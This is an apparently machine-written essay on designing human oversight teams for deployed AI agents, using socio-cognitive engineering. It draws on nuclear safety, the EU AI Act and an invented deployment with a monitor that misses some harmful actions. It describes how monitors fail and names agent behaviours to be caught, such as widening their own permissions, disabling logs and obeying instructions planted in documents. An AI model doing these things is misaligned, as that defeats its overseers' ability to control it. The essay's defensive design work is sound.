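# Socio-cognitive engineering applied to the teams that oversee large AI deployments

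## What socio-cognitive engineering is and who oversees AI deployments

Socio-cognitive engineering is a family of methods for designing a group of people, their organisation and their technology together, based on a study of how people think and work. Researchers have used it to build training software for radiologists, to model decision errors in nuclear power plants and to develop a robot that helps children manage diabetes. A newer possible use is designing oversight teams, the reviewers and managers an organisation assigns to watch a deployed AI system and step in when needed.

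Large deployments produce far more actions than people can read. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out the steps towards a goal on other computer systems, may edit files, send messages and move money for thousands of customers at once. An oversight team can use an automated monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that checks the AI system's actions and picks out suspect ones. Each case that the monitor sends to a person is called a flag. A reviewer judges individual cases. A manager sets the team's staffing, rules and priorities, or decides whether the AI system keeps running. Whether the team catches a harmful action depends on the monitor, the reviewers and the managers' decisions together. A careful reviewer with a long queue and a speed target will probably pass cases that they would stop on a quiet day, and improving the reviewer's screen alone will not fix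 this.

### Three lines of work under one name

In Britain, Mike Sharples and colleagues used the name for a way of designing technology around its users. Sharples, Jeffery and colleagues (2002) described a general methodology that combines software, task, knowledge and organisational engineering, and illustrated it with a computer-based training system for neuroradiology, the reading of brain images. Sharples (2005), in *Socio-cognitive engineering*, listed other products of the approach, including a writer's assistant and a mobile learning device for children. The method starts by studying existing work before turning to new technology. Taylor, Sharples and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a Task Model for Mobile Learning*, applied it in a European project on mobile learning. They stressed separating the study of how people do an activity with their existing tools from the study of how a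 new tool changes it. New tools alter what people do, which then changes how they want to use the tools. The same loop should appear in an oversight team, since a better automated monitor changes which cases reviewers see and so what they need help with. But these projects aimed mainly to build useful tools for learning or professional work, rather than to prevent disasters.

The Italian line of socio-cognitive engineering is concerned entirely with disasters. Adam Maria Gadomski and colleagues at ENEA, Italy's national agency for energy and new technologies, studied the operators and managers of high-risk systems. In *Human organisation socio-cognitive vulnerability*, Gadomski (2009) tried to build computational models of loosely defined human, organisational and cultural factors in large organisations that manage emergencies. The models use TOGA, the Top-down Object-based Goal-oriented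 Approach, which treats a decision as depending on the decision-maker's information, preferences and knowledge (IPK). Cappelli, Gadomski and Sepielli (2011) applied the framework to nuclear plants in *Human Factors in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Management*. A follow-up, *Cognitive decision errors and organization vulnerabilities in nuclear power plant safety management* (2012), presented a network model of decision-making that marks where operators' and managers' errors may appear, and proposed it as a basis for training simulators. The 2009 and 2011 papers each describe their contents as a preliminary demonstration, so this branch is better regarded as a way to describe how organisations fail than as a proven method of prevention.

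The Dutch line of work, led by Mark Neerincx at Delft University of Technology and the research organisation TNO, concerns people and AI systems that work as a team. It began as "situated cognitive engineering", and TU Delft says the name changed to emphasise joint human-machine systems. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues, 2019) describes its largest worked case, a robot partner for children aged 7 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, developed in Italy and the Netherlands. The robot worked in hospitals and at diabetes camps, and an avatar of it ran on a tablet at home, for up to six months per child. Children, parents and health professionals were part of the development team throughout. The Delft method ties each function of the machine to a stated claim about its effect, which the designers then test. This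 would suit oversight teams well, because they can easily add a warning or a second reviewer and never find out whether it helped. However, the relationship in the diabetes project was friendly, and nobody had the job of watching the robot for signs that it was doing harm.

### Human factors, cognitive systems engineering and the joint system

All three lines draw on older work. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits bear on the design of equipment and jobs. Cognitive systems engineering grew out of it and the cognitive sciences in the early 1980s. Baxter (2011) writes in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that the field's founders were responding to the growing complexity of computerised workplaces, to models that treated people as simple processors of information, and to badly deployed technology, as in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They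 wanted to study the mental side of work as automation was taking over the physical side.

The influence of older fields is clearest at Delft, where Neerincx and colleagues trace their method directly to the cognitive engineering of the 1980s, cite Sharples for the new name, and recommend established human-factors methods for the groundwork. Gadomski's group studied the same sort of control rooms using its own formal vocabulary. Sharples's group added software and organisational engineering to the study of work. In practice, someone who designs an oversight team will take most of the tools (interviews, observation, task analysis, error estimates) from human factors and cognitive systems engineering, and use socio-cognitive engineering to combine them.

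The main idea that carries over is the joint human-technology system, which treats the people and machines that do the work as one unit of analysis. Cognitive systems engineers call it a joint cognitive system. According to Baxter, a person using an artefact counts as a joint system, and so do two people working together, but one person alone does not. The analyst draws the boundary to fit the purpose. If the question is how fast a reviewer can judge a flag, the unit is the reviewer and the screen. If the question is whether a fraudulent payment ordered by an AI agent reaches the bank, the unit has to include the automated monitor, the reviewer, and the manager who decided how many flags a day the monitor may send.

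Baxter also considers a joint system worth this kind of study if getting a response from it takes more than a simple action, the machine is partly unpredictable, or events move at a pace the user does not set, and all three are true of overseeing AI agents.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI in a joint system is a tool or a teammate. Xu and Gao (2023), in *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming*, extended the joint-system idea to AI by treating the AI as a second cognitive agent, a teammate that shares goals, trust and control with a human who keeps ultimate authority. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, reports the complaint that those who see AI as a mere tool overlook its effect on how people think. The complaint seems fair. But the teammate model fits oversight awkwardly because it assumes shared goals, and reviewers have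 to allow for the possibility that the AI system is pursuing something else. An oversight team is safer if it keeps the joint system as a unit of analysis but checks, case by case, whether the AI shares the team's goals.

### Organisational vulnerability

An organisational vulnerability is a weakness in how an organisation informs, directs or rewards its people that lets an error become a serious loss. Three Mile Island is the standard nuclear example. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.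 The operators there had also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged the company in a memo to give operators clearer instructions. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that no such instructions had gone out to the plants before the accident.

The operators at Three Mile Island made an error, but it led to a melted core partly because of an equipment problem with the indicator, and partly because a lesson already known at another plant never reached their control room through the supplier. Retraining the shift crew afterwards would not have fixed either problem.

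Cappelli and colleagues observe that such weaknesses stay mostly invisible under everyday conditions, and that long periods without a crisis can produce an "illusion of safety". If an oversight team's reviewers have found nothing harmful for three months, the AI system may be behaving well or the team may be missing things, and the record looks the same either way. There is also no settled science of good safety management. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Organizational Factors Influencing Human Performance in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) acknowledged that experts understood effective management and organisation less well than most of the technical problems that plants faced, even though the industry had been running commercial reactors for some forty years.

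### Who oversees AI deployments

People in several roles oversee a deployed AI system, and in a small company one person may fill more than one role.

| Who | What they look at | When they act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's next step in the user's own task | While the agent works | Approve, refuse or pause |
| Reviewer | Single cases, often flags from the automated monitor | During the work or soon after | Block, reverse or escalate a case |
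| Engineer | Error rates, flag rates and trends over all cases | During the work and after | Adjust the system or the monitor, restore an earlier version |
| Compliance staff | Records, company policy and legal duties | Before launch and after | Require changes, report to regulators |
| Manager | Summaries from the others | Before launch and during operation | Set staffing and rules, halt the system |

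Developers of AI agents advertise the user's role in oversight more than any other. The agent asks for approval before a risky step, and the user can press a button to pause it. The research institute Data & Society points out in *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* that these safeguards work only when the user can recognise a mistake and intervene. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide oversight into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering the agent as it works. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, whose members presumably knew their subject far better than the average customer knows how an online service works. Passi and Singh explain that even a small mistake can spread because agents act fast and across many systems at once, and that the results include altered data and deleted files. A user who approves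 each step separately may never see how the steps combine to cause damage.

Reviewers have the time and the mandate that users lack. Their work resembles what human-factors researchers call supervisory control, in which a person monitors a machine that does the task. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021), which catalogues patterns of teamwork between people and software, classes this monitoring as indirect work because it does not itself move the task forward. It also includes a handover phase between automatic and manual operation, and depicts the person giving some attention to the machine even when it is highly autonomous. A manager who counts only completed tasks when budgeting will therefore see reviewers as pure cost. Counting only minutes per flag would also leave out the attention reviewers need to stay ready to take over.

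Engineers can see problems that no reviewer can, such as a slow rise in failed transactions after an update. But they are likely to miss one disastrous action among a million ordinary ones, because it hardly changes an average. Compliance staff work mostly from documents. They ask who approved something, whether there is a record and whether the law allows it. They can force an organisation to write down responsibilities it would otherwise leave vague, but their findings tend to arrive late.

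Whether a person controls a system or only examines it depends on when they act. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses dividing human involvement into design decisions before operation, operational decisions during it, and review afterwards. It counts the study of past actions as review even if the system is still running. By that standard, a reviewer who reads yesterday's cases and cannot reverse them has no control over them, whatever their job title. The paper also considers it essential to distinguish governance, socio-technical and engineering layers, and the table includes people in each. The manager has the strongest power in the table, which is to halt everything, but the least direct view of what the AI system is doing. If reviewers hesitate to escalate problems, or engineers play down a bad week in their report, that power goes unused. This is the same general kind of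 organisational vulnerability as the memo that never became an instruction.

### From plants and professions to AI

No published work appears to apply socio-cognitive engineering, by name, to teams that oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Using it there is a proposal, supported by work on related methods and in similar settings. The closest match may be a seminar on human oversight of AI that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues organised at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One talk drew lessons from cognitive engineering for overseeing imperfect automation, and the group planned a joint framework for oversight.

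Researchers supervised by Neerincx have recently studied the problem in emergency services. Mioch (2025), in *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders*, held nine sessions with 36 Dutch fire service employees about an AI decision aid under development. The study identified over-reliance on the AI as one effect, and the project's design requirements include training staff to judge the system's advice and to work without it when it fails. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, studied morally sensitive decisions in human-agent teams and found that people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on greater moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. These findings may be relevant to reviewers who must decide whether to allow an action, but the settings differ.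 A fire commander deals with one incident and can often see the fire, whereas a reviewer gets a stream of unrelated, mostly harmless cases from a system that may change within a month.

That last difference is the central difficulty, because these methods were developed in plants and professions whose work changes slowly enough for someone to study it, design for it and test the result before the job changes. The diabetes project went through three cycles of design and testing in four years, about sixteen months each, while the AI system that an oversight team watches may change every few weeks. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) contrasts the calculator, which took a generation to dull mental arithmetic, with AI, which is changing expert work within months. It cites a test of whether AI models can repair real faults in open-source software. The best system solved under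 5% of the problems in 2023, and leading systems now solve well over 90% of a human-checked version. A reviewer's sense of which mistakes the AI system tends to make can become outdated just as quickly.

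## Defining what the oversight team must detect and be able to stop

An oversight team needs a written statement of its task before it can be staffed or tested. The statement should start with the harm the team must prevent, because that part of the design changes most slowly. The AI system may make different mistakes next month, but the team will still have to prevent unauthorised payments. The statement must also specify how long the team has to act, what it may stop and who is accountable for the result.

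### An invented deployment

The worked examples from here on use a single invented deployment with invented figures. A company rents out AI agents to other businesses. The agents pay invoices, edit customer records and send messages, and together they take 1,000,000 actions a day. Ten of these are harmful, so the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is one in 100,000. An automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect and raises 2,000 flags a day. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, so the other 1,991 flags are false alarms and about one flag in 222 is real.

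Even perfect reviewers would stop only nine in ten harmful actions here, because the tenth is among the 998,000 actions that nobody reads. If reviewers also read 2,000 of those at random every day and recognised harm whenever they saw it, they would find one of the missed actions about once every 16 months. A reviewer who released every flagged action unread would be right more than 99% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is almost useless as a measure of whether the team works. Real reviewers will also miss some of the nine, and how many they miss has to be estimated separately. Unlike the company in this example, a real one could count its flags but would not know how many harmful actions there had been.

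### Separating the task from its oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the joint framework that the Dagstuhl group planned, was published in March 2026. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the job and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a problem does not count. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so closing all 2,000 flags by evening does not by itself show that a team has been effective.

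The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds it and has matching parts: the oversight task and its supporting technology, personnel and organisation. In the group's radiology example, the task layer includes an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans and a radiologist who makes the diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining performance. The separation is useful because it puts the automated monitor in the oversight layer, where designers have to list its failures too.

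Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over days or weeks and changes the AI system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. People at every level repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they can't handle to another level. In the invented deployment, people at the real-time level can't stop the harmful action that the monitor misses each day. Only the engineers can do much about it, by improving the monitor.

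An oversight team can aim for handover, error detection or synergy, each more demanding than the last. In handover, people take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. For synergy, they must also leave good outputs alone, and judge outputs well enough that the people and AI together perform better than either would alone.

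The order of difficulty changes at scale. A million actions a day is nearly twelve a second, and no staff could take them over by hand, so halting the agents would halt the service. Handover is realistic only for individual cases. Error detection is the team's main aim, but it needs a limit taken from synergy. If reviewers blocked 5% of the false alarms, they would stop about 100 legitimate actions a day to catch at most nine harmful ones.

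### Filling in the template

The framework includes a template in which designers describe each layer and then the loop at each level. They can skip entries that do not apply. The middle column below condenses the group's own hiring example, and the right-hand column does the same for the invented deployment.

| Entry | Hiring | Invented deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risks | Judge how well applicants fit a job; may discriminate unfairly | Pay invoices, edit records, send messages; may lose money or data |
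| AI system and known failures | Transcribes video interviews and scores applicants; does worse with poor sound, and worse still if English is not the applicant's first language | Agents that act without asking; may obey instructions planted in a document |
| People in the task | A hiring manager who chooses whom to invite and has to work quickly | Customers who give the agents jobs and rarely watch them |
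| Oversight technology | Warnings about sound and transcription errors; a dashboard of fairness measures | The automated monitor, which misses one harmful action in ten |
| Real-time level | The hiring manager ignores a doubtful score and assesses the applicant independently | Reviewers block or release flagged actions |
| Systemic level | A technician compares scores across groups and can stop the system | Engineers track error and flag rates and adjust the agents or the monitor |
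| Compliance level | Compliance officers decide whether reported problems are fairness problems and can stop the system | Compliance staff check records and legal duties |

Filling in the hiring template showed that, with two designated overseers, each might leave a problem to the other. The completed template also lists the risk that bad scores could get through when there are many applicants and little time. However, members of the group filled in the template themselves for all four test cases, which also included air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The group showed that the template can reveal problems, but has not tested whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

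### Four conditions and the questions they raise

The template has entries for an overseer's abilities, authority and intentions, but no standard for when these are good enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) come closer to one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arguing that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

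Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The designer should establish exactly what is prevented when a reviewer presses "block". Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. "Block" is a pseudo-option if the payment reaches the bank before the reviewer opens the flag.

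Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well, even if imperfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would cause. Here, the screen must show reviewers what they need to tell the nine real flags from the 1,991 false ones. A flag that shows a payment without the customer's original request probably doesn't give the reviewer enough information, because the customer may have asked for an unusual payment.

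An overseer has self-control if they can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The invented team needs to consider whether an ordinary person would still be reading properly at the two-hundredth flag, having perhaps seen nothing harmful all day. Hiring more conscientious people would only partly solve the problem, because the job itself contributes to it.

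An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk and give due weight to the interests of users and others. The designer needs to know what a reviewer gains or loses by blocking an action. For instance, someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful case pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

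According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. It would therefore be a mistake to blame a reviewer for an action that the monitor never flagged, because the reviewer had neither the knowledge nor the power to stop it. People seem to sense this. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had such a choice. If a company gives its reviewers responsibility in name only, they may not feel responsible.

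Sterz and colleagues set no thresholds for the conditions. They deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. A designer has to set numerical thresholds for each deployment.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and systems that form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The example company's agents probably fall outside both groups if they only handle invoices and routine records, but a customer could use similar agents for a purpose listed in Annex III.

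The article places no direct duty on the reviewer. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that lets the assigned overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
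- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must also provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

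It is easier to give an oversight team a stop button than to ensure that the system stops in a "safe state". Gaube and colleagues note in their air traffic control case that aircraft in flight cannot be parked or paused. AI agents have a milder version of this problem. If someone halts an agent while it is moving records between two databases, both copies may end up incomplete. The designer has to decide in advance what a stopped agent should finish, undo or leave alone.

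None of this is enforceable yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were late. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains, entry into force often only begins a transition period, and regulators can enforce a duty once it is "applicable".

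Systems on the market before those dates get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. The grace period may not last long for an AI system that changes every few weeks, although it is unclear which routine updates would count as significant.

Meeting the requirements would not guarantee an effective team. Sterz and colleagues compare the five abilities with their own conditions and find almost nothing in the list about fitting intentions. They also note that the list includes understanding the system's output but not its input. This would matter for the invented team, because its reviewers often need the customer's request to understand the action.

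### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the evidence mostly contradicts the legal assumption that people can oversee AI systems if they have the right tools and training. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed human discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. He found that people could not reliably do what any of the three approaches required.

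Green's evidence comes from many settings. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Green also sees a problem in the job itself. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people at some task, then ask those people to check its work, which is harder than doing the task unaided.

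This leads him to a second, political objection, which is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and then shifts the blame to front-line staff. When Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system should be held responsible. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show by experiment that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

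Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that critics risk rejecting what is useful in human oversight along with what fails. They cite cases in which people did catch automated errors. In one, which Green also acknowledges, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. They also describe a design in which a system produces a short set of possible answers and a person chooses only when the set contains more than one. This improved accuracy on certain tasks. More broadly, they argue that nobody can say whether oversight works without first saying what would make it effective.

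This is a fair answer to the first objection as a general claim. Reviewers of AI agents may also do better than judges, because a judge who sees a risk score has to guess what a defendant will do, while a reviewer can often check whether a customer authorised a payment. But this is only a reason for hope until a company has tested its reviewers on its own flags, and Green is right to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the oversight.

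The replies do not resolve the second objection. Gaube and colleagues concede that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and turn overseers into scapegoats. More capable reviewers would not solve this, and might make a bad decision to deploy easier to defend. It helps to name the people answerable for the decision to deploy and to keep that decision open to revision. Green criticises only human judgement at the moment of a decision, so his argument does not rule out oversight at the systemic and compliance levels, which his own proposal would strengthen.

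### When not to rely on human review

Green would draw "red lines" around uses of AI that are unacceptable however well people oversee them, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, he bases the human role on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests, relative to the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if experiments show that it helps.

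AI agents raise further problems because they act as well as advise. If an agent can do permanent damage faster than a person can read a flag, the company should not rely mainly on human review. It should remove the agent's permission to take that action or cap the amount at stake. Case-by-case review will also miss a fraud split into a hundred small payments that each look normal, so engineers who can see the totals need to look for it. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact, and point to guardrails that developers build before deployment.

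Frequent failure is another sign. Green argues that if an algorithm needs a significant number of overrides, its owners should repair it or, if they cannot, withdraw it. If harmful actions in the invented deployment rose from 10 a day to 1,000, hiring more reviewers would be a poor response. The company should also stop relying on review for work that its reviewers cannot judge, such as specialised code, even if someone signs off every case.

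### The team's task statement

For the invented deployment, the statement could read as follows.

> The team stops agents from making payments that the customer did not authorise, destroying or falsifying records, sending private data to outsiders, and widening their own permissions or disabling their logs, while blocking as few legitimate actions as possible. The system holds every flagged action before it takes effect, and a reviewer has 30 minutes to decide on it. If the reviewer does not decide in that time, the action stays on hold and goes to the duty manager. A reviewer may block any flagged action and suspend the agent behind it without asking permission. The duty manager may halt one type of action or all the agents, and a manager and an engineer must both agree to restart them. Reviewers answer for their decisions on flags, provided they had the time and information to decide. The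 head of engineering answers for harmful actions that the monitor does not flag. The head of operations answers for staffing, the number of flags, and the decision to keep the agents running. Agents have no permission to delete backups or make payments above a fixed limit, because reviewers are not the safeguard against harm that nobody can undo.

The 30-minute limit is a compromise. A longer hold gives reviewers more time to think, but it also delays 1,991 harmless actions a day for longer, and customers will complain. The company can calculate how many reviewers it needs to keep to the limit. The power to halt all the agents works only if the duty manager is willing to use it.

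Most of the statement should still hold when the AI system changes, since the harms, the powers and the named people stay the same, but the figures behind it may change. A new version might split one transfer into twenty smaller steps, and a monitor that caught nine in ten harmful actions last month could then catch only six in ten. The number of flags could stay the same, so nothing would alert the team to the drop. The head of engineering therefore has to measure the monitor's catch rate again before each new version goes live.

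## Studying the oversight work before designing it

A task statement specifies what the team must prevent, but not how a reviewer can tell an unauthorised payment from a merely unusual one. Socio-cognitive engineers would learn this by studying the job first, but a company may have to design its oversight team before anyone has done the job.

### The Sharples method

Sharples divides the work into two phases, activity analysis and systems design. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, designers begin with general requirements: the kind of activity they want to support, where it happens, and limits such as time and budget. They then run field studies, watching people do the activity in its normal setting with their existing tools. In parallel, they develop a "theory of use" from research into the thinking and social processes behind the activity. They combine the two in a task model. It covers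 who does the work, in what circumstances and with which tools, how the tasks fit together, and how people reason, manage knowledge and deal with one another.

The designers use the task model to develop a design concept, the basic idea for the new system. They map out the different ways of carrying out that idea, called the design space, then choose one and write a specification for it. They then build, test and deploy the system, and use what they learn to correct the task model.

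In the invented deployment, the general requirements would come from the task statement. For the field study, someone would sit beside the reviewers for several shifts and note what they open before each decision. Suppose they look first at the payee's name and open the customer's original request only if the name is unfamiliar. The task model would record this habit and its danger, since a forged invoice can carry a familiar name. One design concept would be to show the reviewer the request automatically. The design space would include showing the whole request, a summary, or only the sentence that authorises the payment.

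The observer is there because users do not always describe their work accurately. Sharples's group found that users can point out breakdowns in their work and choose well between products, but may describe how they would like to work, or were told to work, instead of what they do. They may also not know that a colleague has a better way of doing the work. Reviewers have another reason to idealise their work, since anyone who admits to releasing flags unread could lose their job. The observer should therefore compare what reviewers say with the system's logs, and should not report individuals to their managers.

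### What the method did in neuroradiology

The best-documented product of the method is the MR Tutor, the training system for neuroradiologists. *A Socio-Cognitive Engineering Approach to the Development of a Knowledge-based Training System* (Sharples, Jeffery and colleagues) lays out the project as a grid of "building blocks". The columns are the method's four kinds of engineering (software, task, knowledge and organisational), and the rows run from surveying what exists to maintaining the installed system. A team can work ahead in one column but eventually needs all four.

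The organisational column probably changed the design most. None of the British training institutions the team surveyed used computer-based training as an integral part of the syllabus. Radiologists distrusted the information in such systems, though they were not hostile to computers, and they learned mostly by reporting real cases as apprentices. The team concluded that the tutor needed authority above all. They decided that it should use the profession's own terms and have controls that matched those on MRI consoles, and that it would fit best into private study.

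The team relied on published experiments for its theory of use. *The MR Tutor* (Sharples, du Boulay and colleagues, 1995) cites the finding that experts can interpret an X-ray accurately after as little as two seconds. Experts then search the image for details that support or rule out their first impression. The tutor therefore let trainees scan a set of images quickly before it led them through a structured description. However, the experiments used chest X-rays, and the team accepted that the results might not apply to brain scans.

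In the knowledge column, the team found that radiologists had standard names for diseases and parts of the body but not for what an abnormality looks like. They created a language for describing abnormalities, and one expert used it to describe about 1,200 cases. At first the tutor covered only one group of easily confused diseases, which the same expert had chosen. Hinkley, du Boulay and colleagues checked this choice in *Computer Based Neuroradiology Training Using a "Small Worlds" Approach to Differential Diagnosis* by asking other specialists which diseases they found hard to tell apart on a scan. The specialists also rated how difficult, important and common each problem was. The 24 who replied listed 117 problems, 105 of which fitted into 21 groups. Sixteen of them named the same problem, telling an inflammation from a tumour.

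An oversight team could copy this survey almost unchanged. Its reviewers might say, for example, that they confuse a genuine invoice from a supplier who has changed banks with a forged one that gives a new account number. The ratings would show the company which confusions to address first. The survey would take each reviewer a few hours, and the company could repeat it whenever the agents changed.

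The evidence that the tutor worked is thin. In a first trial, radiologists learned the tutor's main functions in under ten minutes and found its map of similar cases a powerful aid to learning. That suggests they would use it, but Hinkley and colleagues still wanted to test whether it taught trainees to use the description language correctly. By then at least three years had passed since the 1995 paper, time in which an AI system could go through dozens of versions, and the tutor contained about 40 of the 1,200 cases.

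Even the international classification of diseases, which the team used, had already fallen behind research on some conditions, such as the dementias. Hinkley and colleagues advised recording as much detail as possible about each case so that someone could reclassify it later. An oversight team should likewise keep the full request, the agent's steps and the reviewer's verdict for each past flag, because a label like "suspicious payment" may mean something different in a year.

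### The Delft method and its claims

According to TU Delft's *Wiki Socio-Cognitive Engineering*, the Delft method began when the European Space Agency wanted requirements for a computer assistant for astronauts on future deep-space missions, for example to Mars. The missions had not yet happened, so nobody could observe the work. The researchers had no concise method for producing such requirements, so they developed one.

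Socio-cognitive engineering has three components. The foundation consists of the operational demands (what the people involved need and value, and the problems they face), the available technology, and the relevant human-factors knowledge. The specification sets out objectives, use cases, functions and claims. A use case describes who does what, when and where. A function is something the machine must do in that use case, and a claim states the expected effect that is the designers' reason for including the function. In the evaluation, designers test the claims with a prototype or simulation. TU Delft expects a project to need several cycles of design and testing. Designers also save successful solutions as reusable "design patterns", some of which deal with supervision.

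For one function of the invented team's screen, the specification could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Stop payments that the customer did not authorise, and block few legitimate ones |
| Use case | The monitor flags a payment and the system holds it. A reviewer opens the flag and has 30 minutes to block or release the payment |
| Function | The screen shows the customer's original request beside the payment, and marks whether the account number came from the customer or from a document that the agent read |
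| Claim: benefit | Reviewers miss at most half as many unauthorised payments as they do without the function, and block no more legitimate ones |
| Claim: cost | Reviewers take longer, but no more than 20 seconds extra per flag. They may trust the mark too much when it is wrong |

The Delft researchers want claims to state the disadvantages of a function as well as its benefits. Spending another 20 seconds on each of 2,000 flags a day adds about 11 hours of reviewing. A company that wrote down only the benefit would discover this when the queue grew.

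Designers need the numbers because they can easily write a test that nothing could fail. In *Establishing user requirements for a mobile learning environment*, Sharp, Taylor and colleagues (2003) used the Sharples method with a form that included a "fit criterion", a way to check that the system meets each requirement. For a first-aider's diagnostic tool, the criterion was that the system "can successfully diagnose ailments at a first-aid incident". Nobody could tell from this whether a tool that was right seven times in ten had passed.

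A claim of this kind also remains fairly useful when the AI system changes, provided the use case stays the same. A reviewer will still have to judge held payments after an update, so the company can repeat the test on the new version without redoing the whole study. But if the agents start paying by a route that involves no account number, the use case no longer fits and the claim can't be tested.

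### Cognitive work analysis

Observation alone is a weak basis for design. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues (2023) point out that a record of observed work is "event-dependent", because it covers only what happened while someone was watching, and "device-dependent", because it describes work with the present tools. In their example, Edwin Hutchins recorded in detail how the crew of a US Navy ship fixed its position, but his record did not cover how they reorganised the task when the gyrocompass failed. Naikar and colleagues consider these problems especially serious with AI, because people have little experience of working with it and it is developing quickly.

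Their preferred alternative is cognitive work analysis, a framework that Jens Rasmussen, Kim Vicente and others developed. The analyst studies the constraints on the work, then asks how people or machines could do it well within them. It has five parts:

- **Work domain analysis** covers why the system exists and what its surroundings offer for achieving that.
- **Activity analysis** covers what needs doing in situations that recur, such as deciding whether a customer authorised a held payment.
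- **Strategies analysis** covers the possible ways to do it, such as reading the request, checking past invoices or phoning the customer.
- **Social organisation and cooperation analysis** covers who could do it, whether a reviewer, the customer or another AI model.
- **Actor competencies analysis** covers the abilities that each of them would need.

Designers deliberately wait until late to decide who does the work. People under time pressure avoid laborious strategies, so an observer would never see them, but software may make them practical. For example, no reviewer will compare a payment with two years of invoices by hand. Designers who have already decided that the job is "a reviewer reads the flag" may not think of giving that comparison to a program.

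### A short work domain analysis

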